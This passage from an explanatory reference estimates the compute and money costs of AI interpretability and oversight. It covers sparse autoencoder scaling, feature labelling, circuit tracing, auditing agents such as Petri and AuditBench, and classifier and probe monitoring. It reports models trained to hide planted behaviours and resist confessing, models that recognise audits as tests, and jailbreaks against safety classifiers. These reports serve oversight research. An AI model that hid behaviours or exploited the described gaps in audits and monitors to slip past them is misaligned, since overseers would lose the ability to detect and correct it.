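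So for equal error, the relative cost probably rises with model size, or at best stays about the same. With $a = 1$, making the model ten times larger would double the relative cost if the training data also grew tenfold, and raise it about 21-fold if the data stayed the same. This estimate is weak because it uses only one training run for each model and takes the gain per doubling from a different model.

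### The error that remains

Even for a single model, reducing the error gets expensive quickly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries, with $n$ latents in total and $k$ active for each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\ln n} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the SAE's error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second is a floor that doesn't depend on $n$. The floor may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

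With 32 active latents and 16 million in total, the first term of the error is about 0.10 and the floor is about 0.20. Halving the first term would take about 71 times as many latents, or more than a billion, and about 1,100 times as much compute, but would reduce the total error only from 0.30 to 0.25.

OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. That is a large loss from approximating a single layer, though it doesn't mean that 90% of what GPT-4 had learned was missing, because a language model's error falls slowly as compute increases. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them does so much damage that even a poor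 reconstruction gets a high score.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so the compute used to train this dictionary can only be roughly estimated. If the width was 12,288, the same as GPT-3's, the expansion factor was about 1,300 and training the SAE took 9.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 1% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for one layer. Training dictionaries with the same expansion factor on every layer of a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, again using 40 billion tokens for each dictionary, would take about 26% of the model's training compute. The earlier example, with an expansion factor of 32, took 0.6%.

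OpenAI may also have chosen a fairly easy layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted similar laws to 844 of the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Extra latents helped least in the middle and final layers, and more about five-sixths of the way through, where OpenAI had measured. An auditor who extrapolates from that layer could underestimate how large the dictionaries must be for the middle layers, where researchers often expect to find the most abstract concepts.

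Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations. At each layer, the activations lie near a surface that can be curved and have many dimensions, while an SAE approximates it by adding up a few straight directions. To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces that varied independently in each. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature best predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size, and SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly. It is unclear whether the floor in real models would persist in much larger dictionaries, because only six of the 68 layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate it. Google also trained its larger dictionaries on more text, so the measured gains from size partly reflect extra training.

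Cross-layer transcoders improve at a similar rate. For Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variation is proportional to the number of latents per layer raised to the power −0.16, between about 8,000 and 33,000 latents. Doubling the latents therefore cuts the unexplained variation by about 11%. Their largest transcoder leaves 27% unexplained. If the trend continued, halving that would take about 76 times as many latents. The transcoder would then have roughly 7 trillion parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model it approximates.

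Doubling the number of active latents per token cuts the unexplained variation by about 9%, and it costs much less than enlarging the dictionary because the transcoder keeps the same number of parameters. However, an analyst must then read twice as many latents for every token, which partly defeats the purpose.

### Rare concepts

An auditor usually wants to know whether the dictionary has a latent for a particular concept, and reconstruction error is only a proxy for that. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) by training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model then available to the public.

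To choose their settings, Templeton and colleagues first worked out how best to split a fixed compute budget between more latents and more training steps. They found that both should grow with the budget, with latents growing somewhat faster. This fits OpenAI's finding that the amount of training text can grow more slowly than the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues likewise caution that the pattern may change at larger budgets.

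Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. For several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they then compared whether each had a latent with how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency was above a threshold, which was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that activate at least once in a large sample of text). By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

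The rule has implications for text as well. If an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the text needed grows in proportion to the number of latents, and compute grows with the square. Suppose a billion-latent dictionary reads activations 5,120 wide and has to see its rarest concepts a thousand times each. It then needs a trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for one layer. If a hundred examples are enough, the figure falls to about 60% of that model's training compute, still for one layer. (This is a calculation made for this reference. The number of examples an SAE needs is a guess.)

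This helps explain Anthropic's widely repeated claim, made when it announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results in May 2024, that the compute needed to find a full set of features with the techniques it had then would "vastly exceed the compute used to train the model in the first place". Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. This was an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and they said they had no estimate of how many features there were and no way of knowing when they had found them all.

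The claim also referred to the techniques of the time, which wasted a lot of compute. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary, so it had about 15 million live latents despite being half the size. They did this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Templeton and colleagues suggested going further with mixture-of-experts dictionaries and with methods that learn rare concepts from fewer examples. Either could greatly reduce the compute needed, but giving each rare concept its own latent would still take as many latents.

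It is also doubtful that a "full set" is well defined. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Some of the added latents covered new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. But *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger SAEs may also combine concepts into narrower ones because this lets them use fewer latents at a time. Consistent with this, larger dictionaries weren't always better at detecting known concepts, and the effect of size varied by dataset.

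*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs for a toy network with 64 hidden neurons and a small, known set of tasks. The number of features stopped growing as the dictionary expanded, provided the penalty on active latents was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the number kept growing because the SAE split single features into spurious pieces. If large models behave the same way, some of the features that seem to be missing may be artefacts of how researchers train the dictionary.

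### Latents spent on common concepts

SAEs work best when each concept is a single direction in the activations, so they may also waste latents on concepts that take up a curve or surface with several dimensions, called a feature manifold. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle. An SAE can lower its error slightly by covering the circle with dozens of latents, each responding to a short arc, and it may do this instead of learning a rarer concept.

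Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would become serious. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the error on a feature falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when the SAE assigns $m$ latents to it. The SAE then assigns each latent to the feature where it lowers the total error most.

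- If $\beta > \alpha$, extra latents on a common manifold soon stop helping. The number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, $n$.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, extra latents on common manifolds keep paying off. The number of features found grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a growing share of the dictionary is wasted.

In one simulation, a dictionary wasted so many of its 100 million latents on a single manifold that it found only 3 million features.

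Nobody knows which case applies to real models. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. They speculate that $\alpha$ could be between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how quickly language models improve with size. At the top of that range, a dictionary ten times larger would find about six times as many features, which is wasteful but not disastrous.

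The problem may be smaller than that. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this the more realistic case. They also checked a few Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents pointing in nearly the same direction, which would be a sign of crowding onto one manifold, and found very few. The rarity of some concepts is probably a bigger obstacle to finding them all.

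### Models built to be decomposed

All of this assumes that someone trains a model in the usual way and then tries to decompose it. Sharkey and colleagues suggest building models that are easier to decompose from the start, partly to avoid paying for both training and decomposition.

The AI company Guide Labs has done this and reports in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that larger models become easier to interpret. The company labels its training text with more than 33,000 concepts chosen in advance. Just before the output, the model has to express its activations as a sum of three parts: concepts from the list, further concepts it discovers itself, and a remainder. The model learns to do this while it learns to predict text.

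Guide Labs trained families of such models over a thousandfold range of compute. Larger models detected the listed concepts more accurately and separated them more clearly from the discovered ones. More training data mainly brought the learned concepts closer to what their human labels meant. Trends from the small models predicted an 8-billion-parameter model's results fairly well on three of the company's four measures, and the result on the fourth was better than predicted.

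This is a developer's own result on its own architecture, and the measures test abilities that the training directly rewards. The list of labelled concepts also stays the same at every model size, so the result shows that a larger model learns a given list better, but not how many other concepts it has learned. An auditor also can't use the approach on an existing model such as GPT-4 or Claude, because it has to be part of training. Still, the result is evidence against the view that larger models must be harder to interpret. The rising cost of dictionaries may be partly a consequence of ordinary training, which does nothing to keep concepts separate.

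### Does an audit need a complete dictionary?

How large the dictionary must be depends on what the audit has to establish. An incomplete dictionary can be enough for finding problems, because any real problem it reveals is useful. An auditor who wants to rule a problem out can't rely on one, since the model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with no latent for New York City, where the latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify it.

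Many concepts that safety auditors care about are common in ordinary text, so a dictionary doesn't need a billion latents to include them. Anthropic found a latent for secrecy in its smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and latents for biological weapons and sudden betrayal in its largest. Narrower concepts, such as one step in making a particular toxin or a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour, could easily be too rare for these dictionaries to include.

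An auditor who can name the concept in advance may not need a dictionary. Linear probes can detect the concept at a tiny fraction of the cost, and several comparisons in 2025 found that they did so at least as well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

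*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a broader test, in settings where concepts are hard to detect. SAE-based probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve on the best combination without them. SAEs also looked promising for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, until simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a repeated pattern in which early gains from SAEs disappeared once the researchers compared them with a strong enough alternative.

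*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites earlier work with a synthetic dataset about biological weapons, in which SAE-based probes sometimes had an advantage when they combined information from several tokens. But an auditor with a list of known concerns and a limited budget should probably still start with ordinary probes.

*Position* (2025) argues that these negative results are about the wrong task, and that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknowns. Each result depended on someone naming the concept beforehand, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts nobody has thought of, such as what makes readers click on a headline. This is a fair reply, and finding unexpected problems is a large part of what auditors want from dictionaries, but it doesn't show that SAEs find them reliably.

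A dictionary with lower reconstruction error may not capture more of a model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation. SAEs may do better on real activations, but the result makes it risky to judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error, which is the measure used in almost all of the scaling laws above. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* contains a similar warning about practical tasks. An auditor who pays 3.1 times as much for a dictionary twice the size can be fairly sure of a lower error, but much less sure of finding more problems.

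Changing the SAE's training text may be a better use of money than enlarging the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did, without needing a larger dictionary. Auditors could try the same with other rare concepts by adding text in which they appear more often. This may not always work, because Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be common in the SAE's training text or in the model's own. If it does work, an auditor could cover a dangerous subject with a dictionary of ordinary size.

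## Investigations on demand: labelling features, tracing circuits and running auditing agents

The latents in a newly trained dictionary are numbered but not named, so somebody has to work out what each one responds to before an auditor can use it. Finding out why the model gave a particular answer, or whether it would deceive a user under pressure, takes further work, and the auditor pays for that work again with every new question. A single investigation usually costs very little compared with training a model. The total cost depends mostly on how many questions the auditor asks, how long each test runs and how much of the output a person has to read.

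### Naming the latents

Language models now write most labels. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the usual method in its tests for SAEs. A language model reads passages where a latent is active, with the activating words highlighted, and writes a short description. A second model then receives the description and 14 passages in random order, four where the latent is active and ten of random text, and predicts where the latent is active. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

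Testing a label costs more than writing it. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 latents from a small Llama model cost about $50, with $5 spent on writing the descriptions and $45 on scoring them. Each description went through two tests of 100 passages, so the scoring model had to process far more text than the model that wrote them.

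An agent can also revise its labels. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), proposes a description, tests it against the SAE's activations and tries again. In a trial on 26 latents, this took 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent. It cost 34 times as much as writing a label in one attempt, but still only $0.006 per latent with a small model.

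The last column of this table was calculated for this reference. The prices come from different models and years, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Method | Cost per latent | Cost per million latents |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, small model, no test | $0.0002 | $180 |
| InterpAgent with a small model | $0.006 | $6,000 |
| One attempt, then two tests of 100 passages | $0.09 | $93,000 |
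| InterpAgent with a frontier model | under $0.13 | under $125,000 |

Labelling a dictionary can therefore cost more than training it. Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B has nearly 1.2 million latents, and training it with their fastest code would take about 4,900 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $10,000, while labelling and testing every latent at nine cents each would cost about $110,000. Few auditors need every label, though, and they can label a latent when it turns up in an investigation. Using a frontier model to write 300 labels would still cost less than $40.

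A good label needs both high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that fit the label, and precision is the share of text fitting the label that activates the latent. Recall takes little extra work to check, because the run that captured the activations already supplied plenty of activating passages. Checking precision requires text that fits the label, whether or not it activates the latent, and random text rarely contains any.

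Suppose a latent is labelled "birds" but responds only to penguins, and one passage in a thousand mentions some other bird. Ten random passages would expose the mistake about 1% of the time, and an auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of exposing it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced five cheaper scoring methods, lists the choice of non-activating passages among the things that still need work.

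A language model could instead write passages about parrots and owls, but the auditor must then run the audited model on them to see whether the latent activates, so the compute needed depends on that model's size. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 100 passages of 100 tokens would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per latent. That is trivial for one latent, and ten million latents would take about 0.1% of the model's training compute.

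Some latents also matter more for their effect on the model's output than for the text that activates them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* suggests this is one reason some labels score badly. To label such a latent properly, an auditor has to change its strength and see how the output changes, which again means running the audited model.

### Tracing how a model reached an answer

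Activation patching is the most direct way to trace a circuit. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The analyst runs it on a second prompt about the Colosseum, copies one component's activation from that run into the first, and measures how far the answer moves towards "Rome". The analyst can also test an edge, a link between two components, by changing only what the first passes to the second. Each test needs another run of the model.

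The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of components. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder has about 700 billion pairs of latents. Testing every pair on one 50-token prompt, to explain one answer from a model with 8 billion parameters, would take about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (This figure and the timings below were calculated for this reference.) Most latents are inactive on any given prompt, so the analyst can skip them. With 360 active latents per token, about 18,000 are left, and testing every pair of them would take one high-end GPU around 90 hours.

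Gradients make this much cheaper. If $a$ is a component's activation in the first run, $a'$ its activation in the second and $m$ a measure of the answer, such as how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", the effect of patching is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

A backward pass gives the derivative for every component at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass can replace a separate run for each component. A similar formula covers edges. The approximation can be inaccurate when the answer doesn't change in proportion to the activation, so analysts usually confirm the most important results with real patching.

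Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to latents. The analyst replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and freezes the attention pattern at its values from the original run. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt and the transcoder's errors. One backward pass from a latent gives all its incoming edges, so the computation grows with the number of active latents instead of the number of pairs. In the example above, 18,000 backward passes would take well under a minute of computing at the same speed. The software then removes weak edges, and the analyst groups related latents and suppresses some of them in the original model to check the explanation.

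Reading the graph takes much longer. When Anthropic presented the method in March 2025, it estimated a few hours of human effort per graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. The graph also leaves unexplained whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, which could include an important step in the model's reasoning.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions during the search altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once over a collection of texts and records the latents' activations. For each pair of layers, it then finds a short list of earlier latents that predict each later one:

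$$\min_A\ \lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the latents' strengths in the earlier and later layers for every text, and $A$ holds a weight for every possible edge. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most weights to zero, and the edges that remain form the circuit. This circuit describes how the model handles a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

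On 17 test cases with known circuits, CircuitLasso took an average of 16 seconds, compared with 49 for a leading gradient method. It was about as accurate, with 3.2 wrong edges per circuit against 3.0. Yin and colleagues also compared it with SHIFT, an intervention-based method, on finding the latents responsible when a classifier had learned to rely on gender to predict people's professions from short biographies.

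| Model | SHIFT, seconds | CircuitLasso, seconds | Speed-up | Latents selected, SHIFT / CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 258 | 37 | 7.1× | 49 / 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 371 | 47 | 7.9× | 65 / 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 908 | 107 | 8.5× | 71 / 59 |

These timings leave out the human work of reading the selected latents and deciding which ones encode gender. If a person needs a minute for each latent, the whole job for Gemma 2 9B falls from about 86 minutes to 61, a saving of less than a third, even though the computing is 8.5 times as fast. Nearly half of that saving comes from having fewer latents to read.

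The comparison also covers only one layer, where the method needs one weight per latent. Between two layers, the number of weights still grows with the square of the dictionary size, although computing each one takes a few multiplications per text instead of a run of the model. For two dictionaries of 16 million latents, the size of OpenAI's largest for GPT-4, the full matrix $A$ would occupy about a petabyte. Yin and colleagues traced a circuit through several layers only in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

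CircuitLasso finds correlations, some of which are misleading. In GPT-2 small, it linked a latent for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. An auditor would still need interventions to confirm the important edges, but only a short list of them. Missed edges are harder to deal with. They made up 81% of the method's errors in the tests with known circuits, so failing to find an edge is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that connection.

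### How auditing agents work

An auditing agent can look for bad behaviour without access to activations. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses three language models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor starts with a seed, a short instruction such as to test whether the target encourages a user who is having a manic episode. It invents the user and the setting, writes the target's system prompt and starts a conversation. If the target uses a tool, such as an email account, the auditor makes up the result. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including deception and sycophancy.

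Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and a team at the UK AI Security Institute now develop the tool. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full default audit covers more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each and typically takes a few hours.

Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often and how severely a model shows one behaviour that a researcher names in advance. Anthropic describes four stages, in which a model analyses the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, runs them with the target, and grades the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) applied the tool to four behaviours in 16 models and found that its scores correlated strongly with their own judgements. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* summarises a further test, in which Anthropic used prompts to give models ten different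 quirks. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

### The price of one audit

For $S$ scenarios of $T$ turns each, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = S \times T \times (c_{\text{target}} + c_{\text{auditor}} + c_{\text{judge}})$$

where each $c$ is the average cost per turn of the tokens that model reads and writes. The auditor usually uses the most tokens because it rereads the conversation and plans its next move every turn. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured an average of 717,000 tokens per run of Petri, with 65% going to the auditor, 19% to the judge and 15% to the target. A run apparently covered eight scenarios, which would make it about 90,000 tokens per scenario.

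Providers charge much less when a model rereads text whose computation they have stored, and this discount applied to about two-thirds of the auditor's tokens in Gautam and colleagues' runs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7's prices per million tokens as $5 to read normally, $6.25 to read and store, $0.50 to reread from storage and $25 to write.

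The following example, calculated for this reference, uses Opus 4.7 as the auditor, target and judge. Each turn adds 1,500 tokens, half from the auditor and half from the target, and both models reread everything before it. The judge reads the finished transcript once and writes 2,000 tokens.

| Cost of one scenario | 30 turns | 235 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor and target reread earlier turns | $0.65 | $41.24 |
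| Auditor and target read and store new text | $0.56 | $4.41 |
| Auditor and target write | $1.13 | $8.81 |
| Judge | $0.28 | $1.81 |
| Total | $2.62 | $56.27 |

An audit of 170 scenarios, at 30 turns each, costs about $440, or $4,400 if run ten times. Without reusing stored computation, each scenario would cost about $8.40 instead of $2.62. If all three models were the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, processing the new text in all ten runs would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.0002% of that model's training compute.

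Real audits have cost similar amounts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and paid an average of $0.83 to $1.53 per scenario, depending on the target and excluding the cost of the judge. At those prices, 170 scenarios would cost about $140 to $260.

Repeat runs are worth paying for because results vary. Gautam and colleagues tested their own tool, SimpleAudit, and found that a single run on a safe model typically scored 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9 points, although some of that drop is automatic because the ten-run average included those nine runs.

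Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* names a weak auditor as the most common cause of disappointing results. But Gautam and colleagues found that a very strong auditor lowered all the safe models' scores to similar levels, which made it hard to tell which was safest. The most expensive auditor is therefore a good choice for finding failures but can be a poor one for comparing models.

### How often agents find a planted behaviour

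In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing agents on models with known problems. They trained each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens while investigating a model. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

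The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool uses another model to write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Nearly all of the gain came from models trained on documents about their behaviour. The gain mostly disappeared for models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing.

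Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any type of model. Training an SAE can take several per cent of the compute used to train the model itself, whereas the best tool needs no training and only runs the target on more prompts. On this evidence, an auditor with a limited budget should run more and better-chosen prompts before training an SAE. However, the agents weren't always good at using the information they got, so a more capable agent might benefit more from an SAE.

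Petri didn't improve the agent's overall success rate either. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on 106 seeds for each model and gave the agent access to the 50 most striking transcripts, the rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, though the effect varied by behaviour. Agents with Petri's transcripts recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 without them, but recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. An auditor who wants to catch both behaviours would have to pay to run the agent both with and without the transcripts.

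Success rates like these understate the cost of auditing a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents were told that each model had one hidden behaviour, and a classifier with the right answer checked their guesses. An outside auditor has neither advantage. An auditor who ran 16 investigations, as the researchers did for each model and set of tools, would get up to 160 guesses, and someone would have to follow up each plausible one. The benchmark required 11,648 investigations across 13 sets of tools, and the agents wrote about 290 million tokens.

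### Longer and more realistic tests

In the worked example, 7.8 times as many turns cost 21 times as much. Each new turn makes every later turn more expensive, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns once rereading accounts for most of it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw a similar increase when they extended their audits from at most 30 turns to 235. The price rose from $0.93 to $24.90 (about 27-fold) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from $1.44 to $43.90 (about 30-fold) for Claude Opus 4.8. The longer audits brought out more worrying behaviour.

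Auditors can slow this growth by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary, which Meridian Labs calls compaction. In the example, limiting the history to 100,000 tokens would cut the cost of a 235-turn scenario from $56 to about $35, not counting the cost of producing the summaries. Once the history reaches that limit, each extra turn adds a roughly constant amount to the cost. But a summary may drop the detail that later explains why the target misbehaved.

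Making audits realistic also costs money, and it is becoming more important because models often recognise tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each target model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The models picked the audit only 1% to 14% of the time. To make the audits more realistic, the researchers had the auditor draft four versions of every action and revise each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the target. The copy also chose the most convincing version. This raised the number of model calls per turn from two to 32.

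An audit of this kind cost between $19 and $34, or 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary one. The share of audits that passed as more realistic rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8. These prices assume efficient use of stored computation. The researchers actually paid about twice as much when the target was a Claude model, because their code arranged its prompts incorrectly.

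Judging how realistic audits are can cost more than running them. For a second method, which places the target inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code, Ahlqvist and colleagues spent $10,000 on the audits and $33,000 on judging their realism. The whole study cost about $200,000. For comparison, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large 2025 comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run.

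When an auditor works alongside an agent during a task, the agent's own costs rise too. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), which tests whether agents leak private information, an agent used about 37,000 tokens per task on its own, while the agent and auditor together used about 79,000. The auditor used less than a quarter of that total, and most of the increase came from the agent reading the auditor's notes. But the auditor wrote far more than the agent did, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. At Opus 4.7's prices, without any discount for rereading, the cost per task would roughly triple from $0.21 to $0.64, with the auditor accounting for nearly half of the new total.

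The tests themselves may be faulty, for instance because a task is impossible or its answer key is wrong. Checking them is fairly cheap. According to *Automated Benchmark Auditing*, an agent running on Opus 4.7 can examine a task for $0.40 to $0.80, depending on the benchmark. At these rates, checking 500 tasks costs about $200 to $400, and everyone who later runs the benchmark benefits.

Auditors can estimate most of these costs before they start. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a different kind of audit, which checks whether models that train on their own output really improve. In each audit, four saved versions of the model attempted 1,163 problems 128 times each, producing about 600,000 answers. Generating these answers cost much more than the training being tested, and the three main audits cost $1,465 in total. Small pilot runs, which cost $2 in total, had already exposed four of the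 seven ways the measurements could go wrong.

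## Watching every token with classifiers, language models and probes

Unlike investigations, routine monitoring costs money for every token the model handles, so even a low overhead can be expensive. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro handles 100 trillion tokens every three weeks, a monitor with an overhead of 1% uses about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or 18% of the compute for the model's main training run. (This figure, like the others below that have no named source, was calculated for this reference.) Overheads range from about 0.001% for a probe to more than 100% for a team of large language models.

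### A separate classifier

A classifier with $M$ active parameters that reads everything once has an overhead of $M/N$, where $N$ is the number of active parameters in the watched model. More generally,

$$\text{overhead} = r\,\frac{M}{N}$$

where $r$ is the number of tokens the classifier processes for each token the watched model processes.

The overhead falls as the watched model grows, unless the classifier has to grow at least as fast. If the smallest adequate classifier grows as $N^b$, where $N$ is the size of the watched model, the overhead changes as $N^{b-1}$. For example, when a model with a 25% overhead is replaced by one ten times larger, the overhead drops to 2.5% if the old classifier is still good enough ($b = 0$) and to about 8% if the classifier has to grow with the square root of $N$ ($b = 1/2$). It stays at 25% if the classifier has to grow in proportion to $N$ ($b = 1$).

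The best-known measurement is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which tested Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers. Anthropic trained two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one to check prompts and one to check replies, to stop the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical weapons. In automated tests, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to the cost of serving the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

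An earlier prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model, so $M$ equalled $N$, and it refused about 44% of traffic. The smaller classifiers were much better, but Cunningham and colleagues write that the overhead and refusal rate of these classifiers still limited where Anthropic could use them. The next generation therefore sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier.

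The 23.7% is a ratio of prices rather than FLOP. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced them at the company's public rates. Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Haiku cost $0.80 and $4. At those rates, the average exchange cost 6.7 cents to serve with Sonnet and 1.6 cents to check with Haiku, an overhead of 24%. This was slightly below the 27% ratio of their input prices because Sonnet also wrote the replies, while the classifiers wrote almost nothing. On a model with five times Sonnet's prices, the same two classifiers would have added less than 5%.

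It is unclear how far $M$ can lag behind $N$. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. More training data also improved a classifier of fixed size, so a developer who needs better detection can spend more on building the classifier instead of on every token. But estimating $b$ would require varying the size of the watched model, which neither experiment did.

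For a narrow subject, $b$ may be close to zero. Instructions for making a chemical weapon probably don't become much harder to recognise when a larger model writes them. Anthropic still used Haiku 3.5 when it built the later classifier for Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model made little difference to their tests, because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. $b$ could be larger when checking whether an agent has quietly damaged a large codebase, since the monitor has to understand the work well enough to notice.

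### A general-purpose model as the monitor

The same rule applies to an LLM monitor, usually with a larger $M$. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, warns that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of running the service.

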